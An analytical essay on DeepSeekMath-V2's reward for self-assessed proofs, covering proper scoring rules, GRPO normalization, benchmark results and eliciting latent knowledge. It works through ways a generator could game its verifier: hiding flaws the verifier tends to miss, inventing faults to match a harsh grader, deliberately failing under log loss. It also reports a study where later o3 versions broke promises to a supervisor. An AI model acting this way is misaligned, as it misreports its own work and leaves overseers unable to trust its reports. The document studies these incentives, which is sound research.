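The alternative is to ask the generator how likely its proof is to be correct and to reward the answer with a proper scoring rule, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated probability that it is correct. The Brier score is (q − c)², and lower is better. If the true chance is p, the average score is

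(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. If the true chance is 60%, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 1 gives 0.40. Under absolute error, stating 1 gives the lower average penalty, 0.40 compared with 0.48 for stating 0.6.

Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with a reward for correct answers in a method they call RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

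R = c − (q − c)².

They prove that, for any answer, the model earns the most reward on average by stating the true chance that the answer is correct. They also prove that a model that does this earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore favors both accuracy and calibration. Calibration means, for example, that 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence are correct.

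If the model reports confidence q in an answer that has a chance p of being correct, it earns p on average for correctness and loses an average of (q − p)² + p(1 − p) through the Brier score. Its expected reward is highest when q equals p, which leaves p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. Damani and colleagues consider rewards of the form λc − S(q, c), where λ is the reward for a correct answer and S is the penalty from the scoring rule. They show that the model always benefits from a better answer only if

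S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1.

The left side is the extra penalty for an answer given with confidence p when it is right rather than wrong. This penalty is largest when p is small, because a right answer then contradicts the low confidence. If it is greater than λ, the model gets a lower reward for being right than for being wrong. For the Brier score, the extra penalty is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough to prevent this.

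This is the same trade-off that requires α to be at least as large as β in DeepSeek's formula. RLCR weights both parts equally, which puts it at the boundary. It doesn't reward failure, but it gives little reward for improvement when a model has almost no chance of success. Raising that chance from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward. With DeepSeek's weights and a Brier score, the same improvement would add about 0.054.

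Log loss, another common proper scoring rule, fails the test. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. As the stated confidence approaches 0, the penalty for being right grows without limit, and no finite λ can always outweigh it. With λ = 1, a model that reports its true chance p earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. This is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, then falls to about −0.31 at p = 0.27 and doesn't get back to 0 until p is about 0.65. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than to make an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success. Damani and colleagues saw a model learn this strategy in a toy task, though not when they trained one on an ordinary question-answering dataset.

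A larger weight on correctness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At DeepSeek's ratio of 0.76 to 0.24, an honest attempt under log loss would need about an 11% chance of success to earn more expected reward than deliberate failure. That threshold would be harmless on easy exercises, but a generator's chance of solving a hard olympiad problem can be lower.

DeepSeek could adapt RLCR by replacing the self-score with a stated probability that the proof deserves a 1, and scoring that probability with the Brier rule. If proofs could score only 0 or 1, its existing weights would easily satisfy the condition, since the proof counts for more than three times as much as the self-assessment. A generator that is 60% confident in its proof would then do best to state 0.6, and users could decide how much confidence to require. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the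 reward to several answers with a separate confidence for each, which might suit a system that proposes more than one proof.

The written analysis would still be useful, because no one can tell from a probability alone which step to repair. But if the meta-verifier marked down a stated probability of 0.6 because the generator named no fault in its analysis, the generator would again earn more reward by rounding the probability up to 1.

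### How GRPO changes a small reward

These results describe which responses earn the most on average. Training may not move the model toward those responses if the algorithm changes the relative size of the rewards. The original version of GRPO does this because, after subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

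Shao and colleagues say they used GRPO but don't say whether they kept this division. The formula DeepSeek published for its later V3.2 model leaves it out. The division makes a large difference when every proof in a group fails, as in the earlier example, where only one of the four responses admitted its flaw and the rewards were 0, 0, 0 and 0.24.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the last response without division | Advantage of the last response with division |
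|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |

With the division, the honest admission gets the same advantage as a response with a reward of 1 in a group where the other three get 0. In such a group, a weight of 0.05 would encourage the admission almost as strongly as a weight of 0.24. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which each group has two responses and the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

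If DeepSeek kept the division, its small reward for self-assessment could therefore have a strong effect on problems that the generator can't solve. The division would also amplify minor differences. If three correct proofs earn 1 and a fourth earns 0.88 because its analysis objects to a sound step, the fourth response gets an advantage of −1.73. In groups with both good and bad proofs, the proof scores account for most of the spread in rewards, so self-assessment remains a small part of the signal. An honest admission of failure can still have a negative advantage in these groups, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

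### Normalization and overconfidence

When a model has to state probabilities, the same division can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, with a reward based on log loss. In their simplest experiment, each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes", and the model chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Its average calibration error was 0.002 without the division and 0.239 with it. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.036 without the division and 0.292 with it. The division hardly changed accuracy in either case.

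An invented example with the Brier score shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group give it a probability of 0.7 while the other half give 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.7 scores better by 0.32. On average, 0.7 scores better by 0.04, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But the division makes both gaps the same size. Since 0.9 scores better 70% of the time, training then favors it.

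As this repeats, the forecasts become more extreme. In Bereket and Leskovec's simple experiment, the model came to give the lowest available probability to every category with a true chance below 50% and the highest to every category above 50%. The experiment used a proper scoring rule, but the model gave the same reports that absolute error would favor.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. They proved that the division can make forecasts more or less extreme, or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome. They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, to forecast real events with and without the division. Under both Brier and log scores, the division made the model's probabilities worse and too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as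 without it.

These results don't transfer directly to proof-writing. In a forecasting group, every response is about the same event, so a surprising outcome increases the spread of the whole group's scores, and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. In a proof-writing group, each response has its own proof, which may be right or wrong regardless of the others, and the division scales all the group's rewards by the same factor. RLCR is closer to proof-writing in this respect, because each sampled answer is right or wrong separately. Damani and colleagues removed the division anyway, reasoning that this might help the model learn from cases where its confidence was badly wrong.

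For proofs, the division would mainly change which problems the generator learns self-assessment from. Groups in which all the proofs get the same score would get the most weight, because only the self-assessments make their rewards differ. But in those groups the same self-score is right for every response, so the generator could learn to judge by how hard the problem looks instead of checking the proof. On hard problems the meta-verifier limits this shortcut, since a response that gives itself a 0 without naming a real fault earns at most 0.12. On problems that the generator nearly always solves, it could give itself a 1 without checking and earn the full 0.24 almost every time.

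## What did DeepSeekMath-V2 achieve with this reward?

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal standard at two olympiads and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. These results show that the training procedure as a whole produces a strong prover. They are much weaker evidence that the self-assessment reward helped, because DeepSeek reports no comparison with a model trained without it.

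### One attempt per proof

Shao and colleagues first tested DeepSeekMath-V2 without letting it revise its work, on 91 in-house problems about as hard as those in China's national high school league. DeepSeekMath-V2 and two competing models each wrote eight proofs per problem. DeepSeek's final verifier analysed each proof eight times, and a majority vote determined its score. The table gives the reported average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

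| Category | Problems | DeepSeekMath-V2 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 13 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Geometry | 24 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Number theory | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Combinatorics | 24 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Inequalities | 11 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Across all 91 problems, this works out at about 0.53 for DeepSeekMath-V2, 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for Gemini.

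The judge was not neutral, though, because DeepSeek had trained its own model to write proofs that this series of verifiers scores highly, and the rivals had no such training. For example, DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained under the rubric's strict rule on cited results, which may never have been part of its rivals' training.

An outside test suggests that much of the lead is real. IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 proof problems, half basic and half up to the hardest IMO level. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeekMath-V2 on it three times, apparently without any search, and it averaged 57.9% with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. In the expert grades that Shao and colleagues quote for the same benchmark, GPT-5 averages 39.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.4%. The graders differ, and a human evaluator on Qu's team found that Gemini 3 Pro's grades were sometimes slightly too high, but that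 is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap with GPT-5.

Neither test measures self-assessment, because only the proofs counted towards the scores.

### Revising until the self-score is 1

The second experiment did use the self-scores. On hard olympiad problems, the generator often can't finish a rigorous proof within its limit of 128,000 tokens. According to Shao and colleagues, it then identifies its proof as invalid but has too few tokens left to repair it. They therefore prompted it again with its previous proof and self-analysis, repeating this until it scored its own proof 1 or reached the maximum number of attempts, which they varied from one to eight.

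Shao and colleagues used the 31 problems on the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the candidate problems for the contest. The generator worked on each problem in 32 independent threads. The verifier analysed the final proof from each thread 32 times, again with a majority vote. The values below are approximate readings from their published chart.

| Measure | One attempt | Up to eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the final proofs (Pass@1) | 0.15 | 0.27 |
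| Score of the proof chosen by self-score from each 32 (Best@32) | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Best@32 is the best evidence in the paper that the self-scores are informative. All 32 proofs answer the same problem, so if the self-scores reflected only how hard the problem looked, the chosen proof would be no better on average than a random one. Best@32 would then be about 0.27 after eight attempts. It was 0.42, so the generator must be able to tell better proofs from worse ones on the same problem, at least by the verifier's standard.

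Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can "reliably differentiate between high-quality and flawed proofs". That is too strong, because a model's self-scores can be useful for picking proofs even if it often rates flawed proofs as correct. Suppose 8 of the 32 proofs for a problem are correct and the other 24 are worthless. The generator gives a 1 to all 8 correct proofs and to 8 of the worthless ones. A random choice among those 16 is correct half the time, compared with a quarter of the time among all 32. Selection by self-score has doubled the success rate, but the generator has rated a third of the worthless proofs as correct, and half of the proofs it rated as correct are worthless.

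The published averages are consistent with a lot of overclaiming. A Best@32 of 0.42 over 31 problems adds up to about 13 points, so at least 18 of the chosen proofs, which the generator itself had rated highest, must have scored below 1. If the generator gave these proofs a 1, it was overclaiming by the verifier's standard, but if it gave them a 0 or 0.5, it correctly reported that it had not solved the problem. Shao and colleagues don't publish these self-scores.

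DeepSeek also doesn't report how many threads stopped because the generator gave itself a 1. With an average final score of 0.27, at most 27% of the final proofs can have earned full marks from the verifier. If more than 27% of the threads ended with a self-score of 1, the excess would be overclaims. DeepSeek must have had the thread count, since the self-score decided when each thread stopped.

The rise in Pass@1 from 0.15 to 0.27 is also hard to interpret, because some of it might have come from extra computation alone. The generator got up to eight times as many attempts and could read its earlier work each time. To check this, DeepSeek would have needed a second set of threads in which the generator revised its proofs without seeing a self-analysis.

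### A search with thousands of analyses

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search, in which the final generator both wrote and graded the proofs. The model first wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In each round, DeepSeek took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for each pair, up to 512 in total, and DeepSeek added these to the pool. The search ended after 16 rounds or as soon as one proof passed all 64 analyses.

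Mathematical experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the last | 98.3% |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90 out of 120. On IMO-ProofBench, Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half. Google's Deep Think, in the version that won gold at the 2025 IMO, scored 89.0% and 65.7%. DeepSeek's own experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2, while the benchmark's creators published the grades for the other systems, so small differences between the two sets of grades don't mean much.

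All three contests took place before the model's release, and Shao and colleagues do not describe checking the training data for the contest problems. Qu's team, by comparison, removed every 2025 competition problem from its training set and searched the set for near-copies of the benchmark problems.

These are DeepSeek's most trustworthy results because people decided the grades. But they depend on many separate readings of each proof, whereas the self-assessment reward trains the generator to judge a proof once, in the same response where it writes it. If the model notices a certain flaw in only one reading out of 20, a single self-assessment would miss it 95% of the time. With 64 independent readings, the model would catch it at least once about 96% of the time. A search like this could therefore win a gold medal with a model whose individual self-assessments are poor, though more readings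 don't help with a flaw that the model never recognizes as one.

The results show that the generator could still grade proofs after training to write them. The self-assessment reward may have helped preserve that skill, since it made the generator practise grading throughout training.

Shao and colleagues' most direct claim about honesty is that, on problems the search failed to solve, the generator "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses. This is encouraging because, if it holds generally, a user could trust a unanimous verdict and would know which proofs still need work.

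But the model failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests, so "typically" may describe three or four cases. Shao and colleagues don't give a count or explain who decided that the issues were genuine. They also don't say how many of the 64 analyses had to find an issue for it to count. Their claim would fit a model that reports an issue in only two analyses, which is much less reliable than reporting it in 60.

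### The missing comparisons

DeepSeek's results don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed. The paper includes no run without the reward and none with weights other than 0.76 and 0.24, and its appendix contains only prompts. It also doesn't report how often the model rated its proofs higher than experts did, or even higher than the verifier did.

The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of a run without the reward. Best@32 shows that the generator's self-scores agree with the verifier to some extent. The reward may have produced this agreement by teaching the generator to apply the verifier's standard to its own work, or the generator, which began as a copy of the verifier, may have agreed with it from the start. DeepSeek added the reward because the generator was overclaiming, which counts against the second explanation, but Shao and colleagues give no figures for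 the overclaiming before or after the change.

Without results for other weights, we also can't tell whether 0.24 is a good choice. A smaller weight might have taught the same skill with less effect on the proofs, and a larger one might have reduced overclaiming further.

A second full training run for a model with 685 billion parameters would have been expensive, so it is understandable that DeepSeek didn't do one. Measuring how often the generator overclaimed would have cost little, because DeepSeek already employed experts to score proofs and the generator wrote a self-score after each one. The researchers could have taken a few hundred proofs that experts had marked as flawed and counted how often the generator gave itself a 1. The grades would have to come from experts, because a generator that shares the verifier's mistakes looks accurate when the verifier does the grading.

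### Which later models kept the reward?

DeepSeek used the method again in its general-purpose model V3.2-Speciale. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a related reward on problems with known answers, training small models to write a solution and a verdict on it in one response. The reward is 1 for a right answer that the model judges right, 0.5 for a right answer it judges wrong, 0.25 for a wrong answer it judges wrong, and 0 for a wrong answer it judges right. An answer key determines which answers are right, so the model can't gain reward from a verifier's mistakes.

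The reward for admitting a failure is therefore about the same as in DeepSeek's design, 0.25 compared with 0.24. But rejecting a right answer lowers the reward by 0.5, twice as much as accepting a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is p for a verdict of "right" and 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) for a verdict of "wrong", so "right" has the higher average whenever p is above one third. A model that maximizes this reward would endorse some answers that are more likely wrong than right, even with a perfect answer key and nothing to explain. DeepSeek's agreement term penalizes both errors equally, so it would put the threshold for such yes-or-no cases at one half.

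Moshkov and colleagues at NVIDIA dropped the reward when they trained a Nemotron model with reinforcement learning for the 2026 IMO. They trained a second model to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, keeping only the proofs that came with a written self-evaluation. That model also learned from 236,360 examples of grading proofs. This stage of training involved no reward, but it gave the model practice in assessing proofs, including its own.

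The contest run can be roughly compared with DeepSeek's claim about unsolved problems. During the search, each of the two models judged every proof eight times. Their scores for the best proof of each problem totaled about 32 points, and the official graders awarded 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the submitted proofs earned only one point each. So the system judged fairly accurately which problems it had solved, even though half of the judgments came from a model whose reinforcement learning had no self-assessment reward. A prover can probably keep its ability to grade without DeepSeek's reward, but we can't tell from the pooled scores how accurate that model was by itself.

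A separate jury of models also gave too much credit on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot. If so, matching another model's grades more closely would not have corrected the error.

### QED-Nano

QED-Nano, which Qu and colleagues released in April 2026, is another strong prover whose reward covered only the proof. It has four billion parameters, less than 1% as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. For each training problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point marking scheme that gave credit for intermediate steps and deducted points for common errors. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, then used the scheme to score QED-Nano's proofs.

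But before this reinforcement learning, the team had trained the model to imitate thousands of proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The table shows the model's scores after each stage on IMO-ProofBench and on ProofBench, another set of proof problems. Gemini 3 Pro graded all the proofs.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original four-billion-parameter model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5% | 33.3% |
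| After reinforcement learning (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| QED-Nano with a search procedure | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |

QED-Nano nearly matched DeepSeekMath-V2 without a self-assessment reward of its own, but it may have benefited from DeepSeekMath-V2's reward indirectly by imitating that model's proofs. On IMO-ProofBench, imitation accounts for almost all of the improvement in single attempts, and the reward for proof quality added only half a point. ProofBench gives better evidence that a reward for proof quality is enough to improve proofs, since reinforcement learning added 11.6 points there. Even so, QED-Nano drew level with DeepSeekMath-V2 only with a search that used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

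Qu and colleagues also compared several search procedures using QED-Nano. DeepSeek's method, in which the model grades its proofs many times and revises the best of them using the criticisms, raised the model's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40.0% to 54.0%. Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA) repeatedly gives the model several earlier solutions and asks for a new one, then picks a winner in a knockout tournament with a model as judge. It reached 56.9% with about a quarter more tokens. A model can thus gain as much from rereading and recombining its attempts as from grading them, so the improvement from 0.15 to 0.27 in DeepSeek's revision experiment needn't have depended on accurate self-assessment.

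Strict self-grading can lower scores on other tasks. When Qu and colleagues applied DeepSeek's search to olympiad problems that require only a final answer, QED-Nano's score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the grading prompts reject solutions that skip details, even when the answer is right, and the model may replace them with solutions that look more rigorous but are less accurate. The effect depended on the model, since the same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%.

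The strongest systems have surpassed DeepSeekMath-V2's olympiad results since its release. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO with each of two agent systems. Weaker models in the same comparison still struggled with the hardest problems, and none of their 18 runs solved Problem 3.

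## Does the reward teach honesty or prediction of the verifier?

DeepSeekMath-V2's self-scores agree with its verifier's scores at least some of the time. The generator could achieve this by looking for faults in its proof and reporting the ones it finds, or by predicting the verifier's score and reporting that. Both methods give the same self-score if the verifier is perfect, but real verifiers make mistakes, and a generator may be able to predict some of them.

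### Four things that can come apart

Any self-assessment involves four separate things:

- whether the proof is sound
- what the generator takes to be true about it
- what the verifier will say about it
- what the generator reports

DeepSeek's formula uses only the verifier's verdict and the generator's report.

Honest admission means the generator reports a flaw because it judges the flaw to be real, whether or not the verifier would notice, whereas grader prediction means it reports the verdict it expects from the verifier, regardless of its own judgment. The table shows what each would lead to.

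| Generator's view of the proof | Verdict it expects | Honest self-score | Self-score under grader prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

An honest self-score differs from a prediction of the verifier's score only when the generator can predict that the verifier will be wrong. If the verifier misjudged a random 20% of proofs, a generator that assessed every proof correctly would match it 80% of the time, and it couldn't do better because it couldn't predict which proofs the verifier would misjudge. But if the verifier makes a predictable mistake, such as nearly always accepting the phrase "the remaining cases are similar", the generator can learn to claim full marks for proofs where one of those cases fails.

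Here, a language model takes a step to be false if it has internal information that the step fails and could use that information in its report. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give evidence that such information can survive when the reports become false. They trained a small model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for claiming "derivable" even without a valid proof. In one version of the task, the model learned to say "derivable" almost regardless of the facts. A linear probe, a simple formula they had fitted to the model's internal activations before this training, could still recover the right answer.

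Honesty is also different from accuracy. A generator that overlooks a flaw and declares its proof correct is making an honest mistake. The generator and the verifier are likely to miss some of the same flaws, so a shared error doesn't prove that the generator is predicting the verifier.

### A fatal flaw that the verifier may miss

Suppose the generator has detected a fatal flaw in its proof, and the meta-verifier would give full marks to a self-analysis that either admits the flaw or claims the proof is correct. The verifier catches the flaw with probability c and scores the proof 0; otherwise it scores the proof 1. The self-assessment reward then averages 0.24c for admitting the flaw and 0.24(1 − c) for falsely claiming correctness. I calculated these averages from DeepSeek's formula; they don't come from a published analysis.

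| Chance that the verifier catches the flaw (c) | Admitting the flaw | Claiming the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.168 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.216 |

Admitting a flaw increases the model's reward only if c is above one half. The reward for the proof itself doesn't affect the choice, because the verifier isn't given the self-analysis when it scores the proof.

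The relevant c is the one for the specific flaw. A verifier that judges 95% of proofs correctly might still miss a particular kind of gap nine times out of ten, and a generator that had learned this pattern would get more reward by not reporting such gaps.

The meta-verifier doesn't correct this incentive, because DeepSeek multiplies the meta-verifier's rating by the agreement between the generator's score and the verifier's. If the verifier gave the proof a 1 and the generator gave it a 0, that agreement is 0. A generator that points out a real error the verifier missed can therefore get no reward for doing so, even if the meta-verifier rates its analysis highly.

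DeepSeek could change this by treating the verdict as 0 in the self-assessment term whenever the meta-verifier confirms a fatal flaw, while leaving the proof's own score alone. This would reward the generator for admitting a flaw even when the verifier had missed it. But a fatally flawed proof that the verifier had accepted would then receive 1.00 if the generator admitted the flaw, as much as a correct proof. Lowering the proof's score as well would be worse, because admitting a missed flaw would then reduce the generator's reward by 0.76.

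The threshold of one half is also somewhat too low. The meta-verifier checks only named faults, so an admission can lose marks in more ways than a false claim. If admissions get an average rating of m and false claims always get 1, admission gives the higher expected reward only when c is above 1/(1 + m), which is about 0.56 when m is 0.8.

When c is low, a generator can also earn more by partly admitting a fatal flaw than by fully admitting it. If it gives itself a 0.5 and describes the flaw as a minor omission, its score is half a point away from the verifier's, whether the verifier gives 0 or 1. This earns 0.12 if the meta-verifier accepts the description. At c = 0.3, that is more than the 0.072 for a full admission but less than the 0.168 for a false claim.

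### A sound proof that the verifier marks down

The verifier can also be too harsh. Suppose it mistakes a terse step for a missing one and gives a short but complete proof a 0.5. If the generator predicts this, it can give itself a 0.5 and invent a fault to match. Its total reward, by the same kind of arithmetic, is as follows.

| What the generator does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the 0.5, and the meta-verifier accepts the invented fault | 0.62 |
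| Truthfully claims a 1 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with the 0.5, and the meta-verifier rejects the invented fault | 0.38 |

Inventing the fault raises the generator's expected reward if the meta-verifier is more than 50% likely to accept it. A reader would probably mistake the self-assessment for modesty, although the generator is reporting a fault that it judges not to exist. Counting overclaims would not detect this kind of dishonesty.

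Some adjustments to the verifier's standard are honest. Mathematicians disagree about how much detail a proof needs, and the line between a 1 and a 0.5 partly depends on that convention. A generator that learns how strictly the verifier applies the rubric is learning what the grades mean. It becomes dishonest when it reports that a step holds or fails despite having information to the contrary.

### The vault and the camera

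*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an older form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The video would look fine, but the system could hardly predict it correctly without representing the swap somewhere in its calculations.

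The obvious remedy is to add a component, which they call the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator looks up what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
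- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and says that.

If every label is right, an honest model and one that simulates the human judge give the same answers in training, so the data can't favor the honest one. If people make systematic mistakes in their labels, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies those mistakes. The same problem arises when a verifier replaces the human judge, since a model can learn either to admit flaws in its proofs honestly or to predict the verifier's grade.

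An example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" shows how a generator could know about a flaw that an equally skilled verifier would miss. One person operates a vault and tries to fool a second person, who is watching through a camera. Suppose the camera has a hundred possible weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is fine. The operator is no cleverer than the observer but knows which weakness was exploited. A generator that has spent thousands of tokens failing to prove a lemma, and then writes that the lemma "clearly" holds, is in the operator's position. The verifier sees only the finished proof and has to think of doubting that line.

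Christiano and colleagues looked for a training penalty that would favor the direct translator. Penalizing complexity might work, because a simulator needs a model of human reasoning as a whole, while a translator only needs to connect the system's concepts with ours. But translation could be more complicated than simulation if the system's model of the world is vast and alien. They had more hope for penalizing computation, since a translator can look up results the system has already calculated. Even this fails if simulating the judge on the training cases takes little computation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. A simulator could pass that test by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

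Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, so their arguments don't show how often it would fail in practice. Proof-writing also looks easier than the vault example in one respect, because the generator and the verifier reason about proofs in the same terms. The generator doesn't have to translate unfamiliar concepts to report that step 4 is wrong.

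In other respects it looks harder. An appendix to the same work describes a reporter that can reuse a model of its judge already present in the system, so simulating the judge would take little extra computation. DeepSeek's generator may have a similar advantage, since it starts with its judge's parameters. According to the appendix on labelling errors, even a training method that had some built-in preference for the honest reporter and needed only 10,000 examples would need an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Proof graders, including GPT-5, make far more errors than that. But a generator would be unable to predict some of those errors, and unpredictable errors do much less harm than predictable ones.

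### Why honesty may be the easier habit

A generator can't predict a good verifier's verdict on a new proof without knowing a lot about whether the proof works. Checking the steps gives the right prediction in most cases. To do better, the generator would also have to learn what kinds of mistakes the verifier makes and recognize when it will make one, which might add little reward. If the generator could foresee a full-point mistake on 2% of its responses, switching from honest reports to perfect predictions would raise its average reward by only 0.24 × 0.02, or 0.0048. OpenAI has similarly argued that honesty is the easiest path for a model that has to confess its own misbehavior.

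This argument is strong for a good verifier, but it depends on how rare the verifier's foreseeable mistakes are. If every proof in a GRPO group has the same flaw and the verifier misses it each time, the responses differ only in that those claiming correctness get a higher reward. The other 98% of cases don't weaken the incentive to overclaim on that problem.

Meta-verification strengthens the case that the reward teaches honesty, because the generator has to give reasons for its assessment. The most reliable way to name a fault that the meta-verifier will accept is to find a real one, so training gives the generator practice at finding faults in its own proofs, which it must be able to do to admit them honestly.

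Bottman and Oblomkov tested what happens when only one of two verdicts needs evidence. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. The answer "buggy" earns a reward r if it comes with an input on which the function fails. The answer "correct" earns b without any check, even when the function has a bug. If a fraction p of the model's counterexamples work, then on a buggy function the honest answer earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that models would stay honest during training when pr is greater than b. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run above that threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the cases where it is right.

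Another experiment compared the real checker with a "lottery" that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the rate the model had received before training. On logic puzzles with pr at 0.95 times b, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the real checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. The real checker rewarded the model more as its evidence improved, which could bring honesty back over the threshold, while the lottery gave no extra reward for better evidence.

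DeepSeek's meta-verifier should help in the same way, because a generator that gets better at locating its faults receives more reward for admitting them. DeepSeek's scheme also rewards bluffing less, since a false claim is rewarded only when the verifier misses the flaw. But the experiments used small models, with at most about four billion parameters, and exact programs checked their evidence. A meta-verifier that reads prose can accept a false objection or reject a true one. The experiments also show a limit to raising the reward for admissions. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

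Retraining the verifier on the generator's new proofs also makes the verifier harder to predict. Suppose the verifier catches a certain kind of flaw in only 30% of readings. DeepSeek's labelling procedure uses many readings, so some will almost certainly find the flaw, and the next verifier should then catch it more often. If that verifier catches it more than half the time, the generator no longer gets a higher expected reward by leaving the flaw unreported, whereas a generator that already reports real flaws doesn't need to change.

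If a proof has a flaw that no reading finds, DeepSeek labels the proof with a 1 and trains the next verifier to accept it. So although retraining removes the incentive to hide flaws that the verifier sometimes catches, it can entrench the incentive to hide flaws that it never catches.

### Why the generator may learn its verifier instead

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier, so it can predict the verdict by rereading its finished proof as the verifier would and reporting what it finds. This leaves out information from the writing process, such as the failed attempts to prove the lemma. The prompt may even encourage this omission, because it instructs the generator to re-examine the solution carefully before scoring it. A generator could follow that instruction faithfully and still report only what a reader new to the proof would find.

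Shao and colleagues similarly describe their aim as teaching generators "to evaluate proofs as the verifier does", and say they make the model "explicitly aware of its reward function". They probably mean that the generator should apply the verifier's standard of rigor. But they prompt the generator to be honest while rewarding it for agreeing with the verifier, and when the two conflict, training reinforces agreement.

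Evidence from another model suggests this can matter in practice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other described the reverse.

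Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

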